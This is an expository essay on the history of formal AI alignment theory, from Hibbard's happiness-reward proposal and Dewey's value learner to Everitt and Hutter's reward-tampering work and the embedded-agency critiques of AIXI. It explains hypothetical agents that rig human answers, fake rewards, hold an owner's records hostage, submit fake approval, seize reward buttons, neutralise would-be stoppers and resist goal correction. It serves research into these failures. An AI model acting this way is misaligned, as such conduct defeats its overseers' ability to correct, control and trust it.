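In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that superintelligent machines should get their rewards from human happiness. Under the plan in his article *Super-Intelligent Machines*, designers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines, which would receive a reward when people are happy and a punishment when people are unhappy. Hibbard described the machines' attitude as "unconditional love for all humans".

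Hutter had left the choice of reward to whoever operates the agent, and Hibbard tried to make that choice. But Hibbard's machines still maximised a reward, and he defended that idea for years before he replaced it.

### The exchange of 2003

In May 2003, a few months after the argument about AIXI-tl, Hibbard criticized the Singularity Institute's plans for Friendly AI on the AGI and SL4 mailing lists. He complained that the plans' design recommendations relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a rich company could define them to suit itself.

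Yudkowsky replied, "Yes, I know." He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that it was alarming not to have the full specification. He wrote that a finished theory would refer only to things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations that the AI knows how to perform. Hibbard won this point, although his word "happiness" needed to be specified in the same way.

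Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about politics. Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, which was a good forecast. He wanted elected governments to regulate the AIs' values. Yudkowsky was more afraid of people who would destroy the world by accident. He thought that people who fight over an AI's values are "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because the AI will not do what any of them intended. He is right as long as nobody can reliably give a superintelligence a goal, but whose goal it is will matter a great deal once somebody can.

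Hibbard argued that an AI's safety depends on its values, and that its reasoning only has to be accurate. A baby loves its mother because of simple things like warmth, milk and smiles, and this love grows much richer as the baby learns about her. In the same way, he expected an AI that starts with simple measures of happiness to develop a model of what makes people happy in the long term.

Another list member worried that such an AI might send out tiny robots to drug everyone into bliss. Hibbard answered that drugs make people happy only for a short time and that an intelligent AI would learn this. Hutter had used a similar comparison a few months earlier, and both arguments have the same weakness. Today's drugs fail in the long term because of tolerance and side effects, which a superintelligence might be able to remove. If a drug kept people smiling for fifty years, a machine built to maximize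 smiles over that period would have a strong reason to hand it out.

Hibbard had a better argument against the same correspondent, who hoped that an AI could work out for itself why its values are good and rebuild them if they were damaged. He replied that an AI can judge values to be good only by using other values, so the designer has to supply a starting point. This is correct, but it means that a mistake in Hibbard's starting point would be serious.

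### Smiley faces

In a draft chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of a technical failure. As quoted in Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, would a superintelligence with that network as its goal fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces"? Yudkowsky also told a story about a US Army network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

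Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he would have liked to use AIXI as his example, because its mathematics is clear, but that introducing it would have taken far too much space. He chose Hibbard's proposal because it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Hibbard pressed Yudkowsky to say whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning must lead to "a failure of intelligence" or "a failure of friendliness". He thought the army's network was just stupid, and that the smiley-face story contradicted itself because its AI was clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a person.

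Yudkowsky answered that he meant a failure of friendliness. Any competent AI can tell a smiley from a picture of a human smile, but it also has to put each picture in the category the designer had in mind, and the pictures alone do not determine the categories.

He gave the example of a young AI that learns from three human smiles, labelled as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad. Later it meets 18 new things, including two human smiles, three smileys, some galaxies and some nanofactories. One rule counts only the human smiles as good, and another counts the smileys too. Both rules fit the training pictures, as do all 2^18 (262,144) ways of labelling the new things. Greater intelligence does not remove this ambiguity, because the missing information is about what the designer wanted.

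A programmer could add smileys to the bad examples, but would then have to think of every other fake. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody can correct a young AI for filling a galaxy with something, because it can't do that yet, and by the time it can, it is too powerful to correct.

Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them will learn their categories. This improves on the 2001 proposal, because human agreement is one source of the information that Yudkowsky said was missing. Hibbard had already proposed a similar design in 2004, in which one part of the machine would learn to recognise people and their happiness, with agreement from people as its reward, and another would learn to make people happy.

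Yudkowsky thought that rewarding the machine for human agreement had the same problem. The machine might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" It would know that a speaker is not a person, but this would help only if its goal were the agreement of actual people, and a reward for agreement does not guarantee that it has that goal.

Yudkowsky therefore had the stronger argument about intelligence and values, though Hibbard was right that one example does not prove that every reinforcement learner must go wrong. Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of his proposal. In this version, the AI would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so it would have no reason to kill the unhappy, and it would average happiness over people, so it would gain nothing simply by creating more of them. Yudkowsky dismissed such refinements as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".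 They are sensible precautions, but they all depend on the AI correctly identifying what a happy person is.

Hibbard also objected that he no longer believed in hard-wired recognition. Yudkowsky offered a footnote and a link to his reply, but kept the 2001 passage. He also could not think of any positive proposal in his own *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps one standard piece of mathematics.

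### Valuing the world instead of the reward

Hibbard changed his method after Ring and Orseau showed that several kinds of agent would use a delusion box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) starts with his own dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they were happy. He was judging his mental model of the dogs rather than anything he could see or hear. An agent that cares about dogs in this way gains nothing from a false picture of happy dogs.

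His agent works in two stages. It first looks for the program that best explains its history h of actions and observations:

λ(h) = arg max{q} P(h | q) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here q is a program that may make random choices, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and P(h | q) is the probability that it would produce the agent's observations, given the agent's actions. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.128. The second factor gives shorter programs more weight.

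The agent then computes the utility of its history from the states of this model:

u(h) = Σ{z} P(z | h, λ(h)) · u(h, z)

Each z is one possible history of the model's internal states, such as where the dogs were at each moment. The agent usually cannot tell which z is true, so it averages their utilities, weighted by probability.

One of Hibbard's examples amounts to guessing the position of a switch. Every fourth step a coin toss sets the switch to on or off, and it stays there until the next toss. The agent tries to guess the next position. It can look at the switch, or use a delusion box to see whatever it likes. Its average score per step depends on what the utility function counts:

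| The agent scores 1 if its guess matches | Looks at the switch | Keeps the box on |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch in its model of the world | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that looks is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If its utility depends only on what it sees, the agent can do better by making the box show whatever it has just guessed. But if its utility depends on the switch, using the box only makes the agent lose track of the switch, so its guesses become no better than chance.

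This removes the agent's motive for deluding itself but does not make it averse to doing so. The agent needs to look only once every four steps, just after the coin toss, so it would lose nothing by using the delusion box on the other three. Hibbard noted that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world does not need to keep observing it. Like the knowledge-seeker, his agent avoids only delusions that hide something useful.

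Hibbard also proved that such an agent will not change its utility function if the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program and the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The result agrees with Schmidhuber's answer about the Gödel machine. Hibbard showed that model-based agents avoid self-delusion in two examples, but he acknowledged that he had not proved it in general.

Connecting the goal to the model is difficult because the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything. Hibbard therefore suggested describing the things that matter and letting the agent look for them in its model later. In his other example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. In a real case, it might be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps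 searching.

A description that matched the wrong thing would be worse, and this is the smiley-face problem again. Hibbard assumed that designers would have algorithms for the matching and did not discuss how these would work. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he acknowledged that the agent needs an accurate model, but added that a bad model causes simpler disasters than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. That is true, but an agent could have an excellent model of both people and smileys and still match the words "happy human" to the smileys.

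The critics accepted the general approach of replacing the reward with a utility function. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm set reward maximisers aside because they might hijack their rewards. They discussed machines whose utility functions value states of affairs, citing Hibbard and Dewey. The dispute about reward channels therefore mattered less to them, but they still thought it very hard to write down what people value.

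### A learner that cannot act

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper for the 2012 AGI conference, addressed concerns about harmful side effects. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to compute pi may wipe out humanity to get more computers. Hibbard preferred to call such behaviour "unintended instrumental actions" rather than drives or goals, because the utility function already defines all of the agent's goals. He argued that if the function's value falls whenever people suffer, the agent has no reason to take their resources.

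People cannot write down their own values accurately, so a machine has to learn them. Learning them well requires a powerful machine, but a powerful machine is not safe until it has learned them. Hibbard's solution was to separate the learner from the agent that acts. The learner receives a record h₀ of people's lives and conversations, finds the program that most probably produced it, and outputs that program.

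Hibbard proves that the search ends. Here he gives a program of n bits a weight of 4^(−n). A program that lists all the observations explains the record perfectly, so its score equals its weight. Any longer program has a lower weight and cannot explain the record better, so the learner only has to check programs up to the length of that list program.

Hibbard also proves that the learner will report the best model accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions. A model's score depends only on the model and the record, and the record is complete before the learner reports. The learner therefore cannot raise a score by changing the world, and it does not predict what people will do with its report. Hibbard admits the result may seem obvious, but thinks it worth proving because unintended behaviour can be so subtle.

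Hibbard's proof is sound for the learner as he defines it, but his plan also needs agents that act while the learner watches, because a record of passive observation would not reveal enough about the effects of actions. He assigns this role to many "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents". His method for building a safe superintelligence therefore depends on already having safe AIs that are about as capable as people.

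The proof also doesn't cover the second agent, which uses the model to act in the world. This agent asks simulated people to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. The raters keep the values they had at the start, so the agent gains nothing by changing what real people want. It counts only the people on a fixed list, so it has no reason to create new ones who are easier to please. The lowest ratings count for more, so that the agent directs its help to those who need it most. Hibbard was unsure whether the agent should later update the list and the values. Updating them would reflect how people change, but an agent whose utility function changes may also go wrong.

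He did not prove that this agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argued that none of its unintended instrumental actions will cause human extinction, because every sane person rates extinction close to zero. That conclusion does not follow for an agent that maximises the average rating. Suppose the present world has a rating of 0.5, and a plan has a 90% chance of raising this to 0.9 and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The plan's expected rating is 0.81, so the agent adopts it. Giving more weight to low ratings helps, but not enough. If the agent takes the square root of each rating, for example, the plan still scores 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the present world.

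Hibbard thought the greater danger was military and economic competition, in which people would deliberately build AIs to work against other people. He had held much the same view in 2003.

### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* appeared at the same 2011 conference as Ring and Orseau's papers. Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since people have other goals, he wrote, such agents "will often work at cross-purposes to us".

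Dewey argues that training a reward maximiser will not make it share our goals, because it learns only how to get more rewards. If people reward it for cleaning rooms, it will clean them for as long as that is the best way to get rewards, but it may do something quite different once it finds a better way. This argument is strong for agents like AIXI, which maximise reward by definition. It is less clear for a program that people have merely trained with rewards, because the training might leave it with some other goal.

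Dewey's value learner does not know its utility function in advance. In each cycle it chooses:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{h} P₁(h | past, aₖ) · Σ{U} P₂(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a complete history, including its future part, and P₁ is the probability of that history if the agent takes action aₖ. The inner sum runs over every utility function U that might be the right one. P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is right, given everything that happens in h. The agent therefore judges each possible future by the utility functions that would be probable if that future happened.

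*Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the idea with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to a utility function in which only a delivery to home counts, and 40% to one in which only a delivery to work counts. A correct delivery is worth 1, so flying straight home has an expected value of 0.6. The drone could also phone first to find out where to go. The sandwich would get cold, which lowers the value of the delivery by 0.1, so phoning has an expected value of 0.9.

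A drone that judged everything by its present probabilities would fly straight home without phoning. It would value a delivery to the home at 0.6 and one to the office at 0.4. If it phoned, it would have a 60% chance of flying home and a 40% chance of flying to the office, for an expected value of 0.52, or 0.42 after deducting 0.1 for the call. That is less than the 0.6 it expects from flying straight home. The value learner phones because it takes into account that the answer will change how it ought to judge the delivery.

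The same feature can also give the drone a reason to rig the answer. Suppose that calling doesn't reduce utility but flying to the office reduces it by 0.3. Asking honestly is then worth 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.88. Now suppose the drone can persuade whoever picks up the phone to say "home" regardless of the truth. If P₂ treats that word as conclusive, the drone expects a utility of 1 from rigging the answer. If P₂ recognises that a rigged answer is no evidence, the probability that "home" is correct stays at 60%, and rigging the answer is worth only 0.6.

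The goal the agent pursues therefore depends on P₂, which Dewey left to the designer. According to Dewey, a value learner can learn to pursue any goal, but its designers first have to tell it what counts as evidence. This is much harder than it sounds. A drone that is wrong about the wind will miss its target and can learn from the miss, but if it is wrong about what counts as evidence of its goal, it will pursue the wrong goal without noticing, because it judges the result by the same mistaken standard.

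### Hutter's group and the rigged answer

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) works out when agents that learn their values have a reason to influence what they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason. One of its principles is that an agent should not expect its actions to change, on average, its beliefs about values. The honest phone call meets this condition. It has a 60% chance of making the drone certain of "home" and a 40% chance of ruling "home" out, so the drone's average confidence in "home" stays at 60%. Rigging the call raises that average to 100%.

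Tom Everitt, working with Hutter at the Australian National University, used a version of this principle to repair reinforcement learning. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), a person with a utility function u* looks at the state s of the world and sends the reward u*(s). The agent receives a number r, which may differ from u*(s) because the agent can tamper with the signal, and treats r as evidence about u*.

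Treating the reward as evidence about the utility function does not by itself stop the agent from faking the reward. After receiving r in state s, the agent rules out every utility function that does not assign the value r to s, so it values each state at exactly the reward it receives there. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent ranks its actions just as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

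They therefore restrict the agent's actions. The agent can predict its reward using either B, its ordinary beliefs about what its sensor will show, or C, its beliefs about how much u* values the state. Unless someone has tampered with the signal, B and C should give the same probabilities. The agent may take an action only if B and C would agree in every state that could result.

In their chess example, the agent is unsure which of two utility functions is right:

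| | Weight | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1. The reward of 1 in a lost position rules out u₁, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and scores 1. The restriction forbids this because B predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while C gives it a probability of 1/3. Losing without changing the sensor is allowed, but it is worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

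Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the value of an action is Σ{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s). The received reward does not appear in this sum, so the agent has nothing to gain by faking it, and the designer doesn't need to list every way of tampering with a sensor. Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state that faked the top reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states that did not fake the reward.

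The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designer must also make B and C agree whenever the reward signal is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter only sketch how to do this. Their agent might still corrupt its reward signal by accident, or someone else might corrupt it.

They also found that one of the candidate utility functions may value the sensor reading itself, which is a harder problem to fix. Such a function fits every reward the agent could receive, whether genuine or fake, so no evidence can rule it out. The agent is safe only if this function starts with a low enough weight.

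### Which goals an agent protects

A value learner must also be willing to keep learning. If at each step it simply adopted its latest estimate of what is valuable as its goal, it would expect further learning to change that goal, and might try to prevent the change by learning nothing. Its goal-content integrity, the tendency to preserve its current goals, would then work against the designer. Everitt and Hutter note that in an extreme case the agent would remove its own ability to learn.

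In their paper on self-modification from the same year, Everitt and colleagues distinguished three kinds of agent by how they judge a change of goal. Suppose an agent now gets a utility of 0.6 per step and can adopt a utility function that gives 1 per step whatever happens. If it adopted that function, it would stop doing anything useful.

| Agent | Value of adopting the new function | Value of keeping the old one | Result |
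|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 | 0.6 | Adopts it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Doesn't care |
| Realistic | 0 | 0.6 | Refuses it |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to protect its goal. The hedonistic agent judges outcomes by its future utility function, and the ignorant agent doesn't foresee how changing its utility function would affect its behaviour.

Dewey's learner can be realistic and still learn. The inner sum in his formula, Σ{U} P₂(U | h) · U(h), assigns one number to each history, so it is itself a utility function, and it never changes. New evidence changes only which outcomes score well. A realistic agent would therefore accept new evidence but protect P₂ from change, even if the designer had got P₂ wrong.

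### The report of 2018

Everitt and Hutter brought these problems together in a longer report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). They define misalignment as the average gap between the agent's utility and its designer's, over the histories that the agent's behaviour actually leads to. After putting both utilities on a common scale, they prove that:

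value to the designer ≥ value to the agent − misalignment

If an agent achieves 0.9 by its own standard and the misalignment is 0.2, its behaviour is worth at least 0.7 to the designer. If the misalignment is 2, the guaranteed minimum falls to −1.1. These are only lower bounds, so a badly misaligned agent can still be useful if it is too weak to do much harm. Everitt and Hutter thought this described most AI systems at the time.

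They then looked for ways an agent could exploit its goal. In one of their stories, a program that looks after a computer system discovers that a number in memory always matches its reward. It raises the number enormously and encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower it. Their remedy is to have the agent predict possible futures and judge them by its current reward function, instead of adding up the rewards it expects to receive. A future in which the system is encrypted then gets a terrible score. They call this "simulation optimization" and suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to use it for self-modifying agents.

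This approach does not help if the reward function is wrong to begin with. The cited example is a real agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in a small circle, hitting the same targets for points and crashing into other boats. The approach also does not stop an agent from fooling its own cameras.

Everitt and Hutter are even more pessimistic about rewards given by people, the arrangement Hutter originally had in mind for AIXI. They conclude that such rewards offer "more problems than solutions". Hutter had written in 2003 that an intelligent agent might threaten its teachers. In the report, a household robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward, anyone comes too close, or its power supply drops.

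They preferred an agent that keeps learning its reward function from people while it works. If it fools its cameras, people can tell it that the situation is bad, and it has to improve the situation or find a new trick. But the agent can also interfere with what people tell it. In another of their stories, a city lets an AI run its services and learn from feedback that residents submit online. The AI discovers that it can submit feedback too, and soon it is submitting approval of everything it does. The report discusses ways to remove the motive for this interference. A 2019 paper on reward tampering has since replaced the report.

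### Back to rewards, and on to general utilities

Other work from Hutter's group kept the reward but tried to limit what the agent could gain by seizing control of it. In their 2020 paper on unambitious AI, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter proposed an agent that works in short episodes and tries to maximise only the reward in the current one. A human operator sits with it in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode, so anything the agent caused in the outside world would come too late to increase that reward. They prove that the agent eventually stops trying to influence the outside world, given an assumption about which models its prior favours.

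The new agent resembles the Azathoth Equation, the short-sighted agent that Yudkowsky remembered Hutter inventing. It is more useful because the operator can reward it for solving problems during the episode. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and it doesn't stop the agent from trying to manipulate the operator inside the room.

Cohen and Hutter, with Michael Osborne, generalised the case against reward maximisers in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent cannot tell from its experience so far whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

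The agent can find out by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. As with the delusion box, the agent risks one step's reward for a chance at many more, so even a 1.5% probability that the camera explanation is right can make the trick worth trying. If the trick works, the agent has a reason to make sure nobody ever takes the paper away.

The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the agent is good at forming hypotheses, plans rationally and has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended. A designer could try to make one of these assumptions false, but if they all hold, the argument applies to other ways of telling an agent about its goal as well as to rewards. A value learner that relies on what people say may be uncertain whether its goal is what they want or the words that reach its microphone. Everitt and Hutter had already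 encountered this problem in the form of a utility function that no evidence can rule out.

Hutter had therefore put his name to an argument quite close to the one that, according to Yudkowsky, had convinced him before 2012. But Hutter could have changed his mind in the ten years after 2012, so this does not show that Yudkowsky remembered their conversation correctly.

Hutter and Cole Wyeth's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a more general utility function. Their continuity condition roughly means that events in the very distant future can change the utility only slightly. A utility function that gives full utility if someone ever presses the button fails this condition, because an agent that has waited a million steps could still get the full utility from a single press.

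More general utilities also make AIXI's missing probability more important. Suppose the agent's prior gives an action a 0.5 probability of utility 1 and a 0.3 probability of utility 0.5, leaving the remaining 0.2 unassigned. If the missing probability means death, and death has a utility of 0, the action's expected utility is 0.65. If it means ignorance, a cautious agent assumes the worst outcome that could still happen. If that outcome has a utility of −1, the expected utility is only 0.45. When rewards cannot fall below 0, the two readings give the same answer, so the difference was easy to overlook in the original AIXI.

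Hibbard's and Dewey's utilities are both functions of the agent's history, so an agent of this kind could in principle use either, as long as the function is continuous. But Hibbard's agent looks for happy people in a single model of the world, while AIXI considers every program that fits its observations. Two programs that make the same predictions may have nothing else in common, so AIXI's designer would need a way to find the people in all of them.

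## The agent that stands outside its world: self-modelling from 2012 on

Hibbard, Dewey and Hutter's group changed what the agent values, but most of their designs kept AIXI's assumption that the agent is outside its world. Every hypothesis in AIXI's formula is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns perceptions, and nothing else passes between the agent and the program. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the problems with this assumption, compares such an agent to a person called Alexei playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can lose the game by making a bad move, but nothing in the game can damage his brain.

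The objection that AIXI cannot represent itself combines two complaints. The first is that none of AIXI's hypotheses contains AIXI, because they are computable and AIXI isn't. AIXI-tl has a similar problem, because it needs far more steps per cycle than the programs it considers.

The other complaint is that AIXI plans as if it will always choose by the same rule, which would be true even if AIXI were among its own hypotheses. Its formula takes a maximum over its actions at every future cycle, whatever has happened by then. AIXI can predict a world in which its actions have no effect, but not one in which damage to its program makes it choose badly.

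Suppose a robot has 100 steps left and earns a reward of 0.6 per step. It finds a sealed cabinet containing either a tool that would raise its reward to 0.9 per step or a magnet that would scramble its program and end its earnings. A robot that accounts for this danger should open the cabinet only if the tool is more than 67% likely, because 90 times that probability must exceed the 60 it would earn by leaving the cabinet shut. AIXI predicts that it would go back to work after finding the magnet, losing only one step's reward, so it opens the cabinet if the tool is more than about 2% likely.

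Bostrom argues that an agent protects its goal because it foresees that a changed goal would lead it to act differently. AIXI can't foresee this because of the same blind spot. If an engineer planned to rewrite the machine so that it minimised reward, AIXI would have no reason to give up any reward to prevent the change itself.

AIXI could still resist people who want to correct its goal. It could learn that its rewards tend to fall after engineers open its case, and it would then keep engineers away without understanding what they do there.

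### A program that the world runs

In 2011, Orseau and Ring had let the environment rewrite the agent's code, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still ran that code. Their *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removed the outside computer. They objected that a machine built to AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act. They borrowed an idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had proposed looking for the best program a given computer can run, with a default action whenever the program is too slow.

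Orseau and Ring made the change in two stages. A "space-embedded" agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, where anything may alter them, but still runs on the computer outside it. Such an agent can at least predict that people will give it new sensors or better code. Orseau and Ring point out that neither AIXI nor AIXI-tl can do this even in principle. The Gödel machine can't either, although one could let outsiders submit new code to it with a proof that the code is better.

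For the "space-time-embedded" agent, the environment does the computing as well. The definition is:

π* = arg max{π₁ : ℓ(π₁) ≤ l} V(π₁)

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here π₁ is the program that the designers install, which may have at most l bits, and πₜ is whatever the world has turned it into by step t. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each such change, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the starting program with the highest expected total utility, given that the world can change the program after it is installed.

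The formula has no separate terms for actions or perceptions, and its only max comes at the beginning. The designers choose once and physics determines everything afterwards, whereas in AIXI's formula the agent chooses in every cycle.

Orseau and Ring's example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 for every step in which one pattern, its "heart", stays intact. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy the heart.

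Suppose the designers can choose between two programs. Program A does nothing, and its heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step. Program B starts by building a wall, so its heart has only an 80% chance of surviving the first step but a 99% chance at each later step. Over three steps, A's heart lasts 2.44 steps on average and B's lasts 2.38, so the designers should install A. Over ten steps, the averages are 5.9 and 7.6, so the designers should install B.

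Program B protects its heart even though it may contain no statement that hearts are valuable. Orseau and Ring note that the optimal program does not need to represent the utility function. A program that lets something ruin its code will usually score badly, so the designers will reject it. This answers the complaint that AIXI has no reason to protect its goal.

The drawback is that optimality becomes a property of the designers' choice rather than of anything the running agent does. Orseau and Ring accept this, and say that only processes such as the programmers exercise "genuine choice". Their definition gives no method for finding the best program and does not specify u, so the designers still have to set the goal. They could define u over the whole grid, for example as the number of cells switched on.

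Even the agent's boundary becomes unclear, since its patch of cells may soon mix with its surroundings. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) thought the model seemed to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubted it was a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

### The anvil

In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Rob Bensinger restated the objection as a dialogue on LessWrong. He speaks for Yudkowsky and himself, and an invented character, Xia, defends AIXI. His main example is an AIXI-like robot that drops an anvil on its own head because it can't conceive of its own death.

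Xia suggests fitting AIXI-tl with a scanner that reads its own transistors, so that it can learn how its hardware works. Bensinger answers that AIXI-tl would learn to predict the scanner's output but would still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories. The scanner's data cannot change this assumption, because it is part of AIXI-tl's definition.

Xia then suggests training. A person could punish the robot a little whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger has three replies:

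- The robot would learn what its programmers think is deadly, which may differ from what is deadly.
- It might suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff, and small punishments would not stop it from checking.
- It would notice that a hand moves towards the punishment button each time, and would expect no punishment when nobody is there.

The last reply is the most serious, because it applies to any lesson that depends on a supervisor, including lessons about goals.

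Xia's best idea is to include programs that halt, so that AIXI can predict an end to its perceptions. Bensinger objects that such programs will always be more complicated than ones that keep running. If the rule "stop when the anvil lands" takes ten extra bits, the program containing it starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the same program without it. Both programs make the same predictions until the anvil lands, so AIXI's experience never corrects the ratio between their weights.

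This argument is weaker than it looks. AIXI's usual prior already includes programs that stop producing perceptions. More importantly, a program that simulates the robot's laboratory needs no special rule about death to predict that a crushed camera sends no picture and a crushed receiver brings no reward. An AIXI that had learned some physics could therefore avoid anvils for good reasons.

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, one reader asked why two identical machines with cameras and mirrors couldn't learn to recognise each other. Another answered that this would not teach them about death, because a machine would keep receiving input after its twin was destroyed, and the destruction would be just another observation. The first reader then imagined several AIXI-tl machines that could also read each other's inputs. If an anvil fell on one, the others would see its input turn to garbage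 and might conclude that anvils are bad for machines like themselves. Bensinger had also argued that people manage not to drop anvils on their heads, and a parent replied that his children would have made that kind of mistake without constant supervision.

One defender on LessWrong argued for a long time that a Solomonoff learner could work out nearly everything about its own body by finding a program that simulates the whole room, including the robot's camera and wires and a close approximation of its processor. When he followed the signals through such a simulation, he noticed that events in the simulated room can reach the processor's input wire, but the voltage on its output wire always comes from the action that AIXI's formula is considering. He conceded that this was a gap in his argument, although a later comment made him unsure again.

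AIXI can therefore learn to avoid damage to its camera, arms and wires. It could also discover that a chip in the room seems to carry out AIXI's own calculations. But it would treat the chip as a record of its thinking, and would expect to think just as well after someone wiped the chip. The anvil is the critics' most famous example, but the magnet in the cabinet and the engineer with new code illustrate the problem better.

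Bensinger also thought that agents like AIXI would not improve themselves explosively, and so were not plausible candidates for either Friendly or unfriendly AI. Yet he wrote in the same dialogue that AIXI would eventually seize its reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it. Both claims can be true only if someone else makes the machine powerful enough to be dangerous, because it would not know how to make itself more powerful.

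He proposed that the agent learn "bridge hypotheses", beliefs about how its experiences correspond to physical states of its own hardware. It would look for the simplest lawful world in which its data are likely to occur, instead of the simplest program that could send it those data. He admitted that the proposal was informal and that nobody had shown it would work better.

### Two games for a physical AIXI-tl

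Another researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned the complaint into games that year. In the precommitment game, a robot carries goods worth $1 and meets a partner carrying goods worth $100. The partner is willing to trade, but it can't simulate the robot and doesn't trust it, so it reads the first eight registers of the robot's memory. The partner drops its goods only if those registers contain a simple program that will make the robot drop its own goods and then wait.

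A short hard-coded program wins the $100, but AIXI-tl never does, no matter how large it is or how often it plays. It controls only its output register, but to win it would have to briefly replace its own program.

In the other game, both players get 2 if they cooperate. The robot can exploit its partner and get 3, but only after a long computation that makes it warm. A wary partner defects as soon as it detects the heat, and both then get 1. AIXI-tl runs through its huge set of programs in every cycle, so it is always warm and gets 1, while a simple program that cooperates without a long computation gets 2.

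Hutter's theorem about AIXI-tl still holds, since it concerns an agent whose work tape nobody can read. But his claim that AIXI-tl is superior to every other agent with the same bounds is false for physical machines.

The partner in the precommitment game would trade with any robot that arranged its memory correctly, and the partner in the heat game reacts to warmth from any source. Neither game is therefore designed to punish one particular agent, though somebody can invent such a world for any agent. Orseau and Ring had made the same observation about worlds that can read an agent's code.

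A LessWrong reader gave a better reply, suggesting that AIXI-tl run inside a wrapper, with complete programs as its "actions". The machine would save a backup of AIXI-tl, run the chosen program in a restricted language whose programs always halt, and then restore the backup. This agent could win the $100 without changing AIXI-tl's definition.

With the wrapper, AIXI-tl can rewrite the machine, but it still doesn't understand what it is doing. It wouldn't know that its survival depended on the backup, so it might well delete the backup for one more dollar if the wrapper allowed it.

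### Reflective oracles

The critics wanted hypotheses that contain agents like the one doing the reasoning. The obvious way to build them, simulation, fails because two programs that each predict the other by simulating it never finish. Prediction can also lead to paradox, because a program could look up what it is going to do and then do the opposite.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided both problems with an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program gives the oracle another program M and a probability p, and asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. The rules are:

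- If M returns 1 with a probability above p, the oracle must answer 1.
- If the probability is below p, it must answer 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

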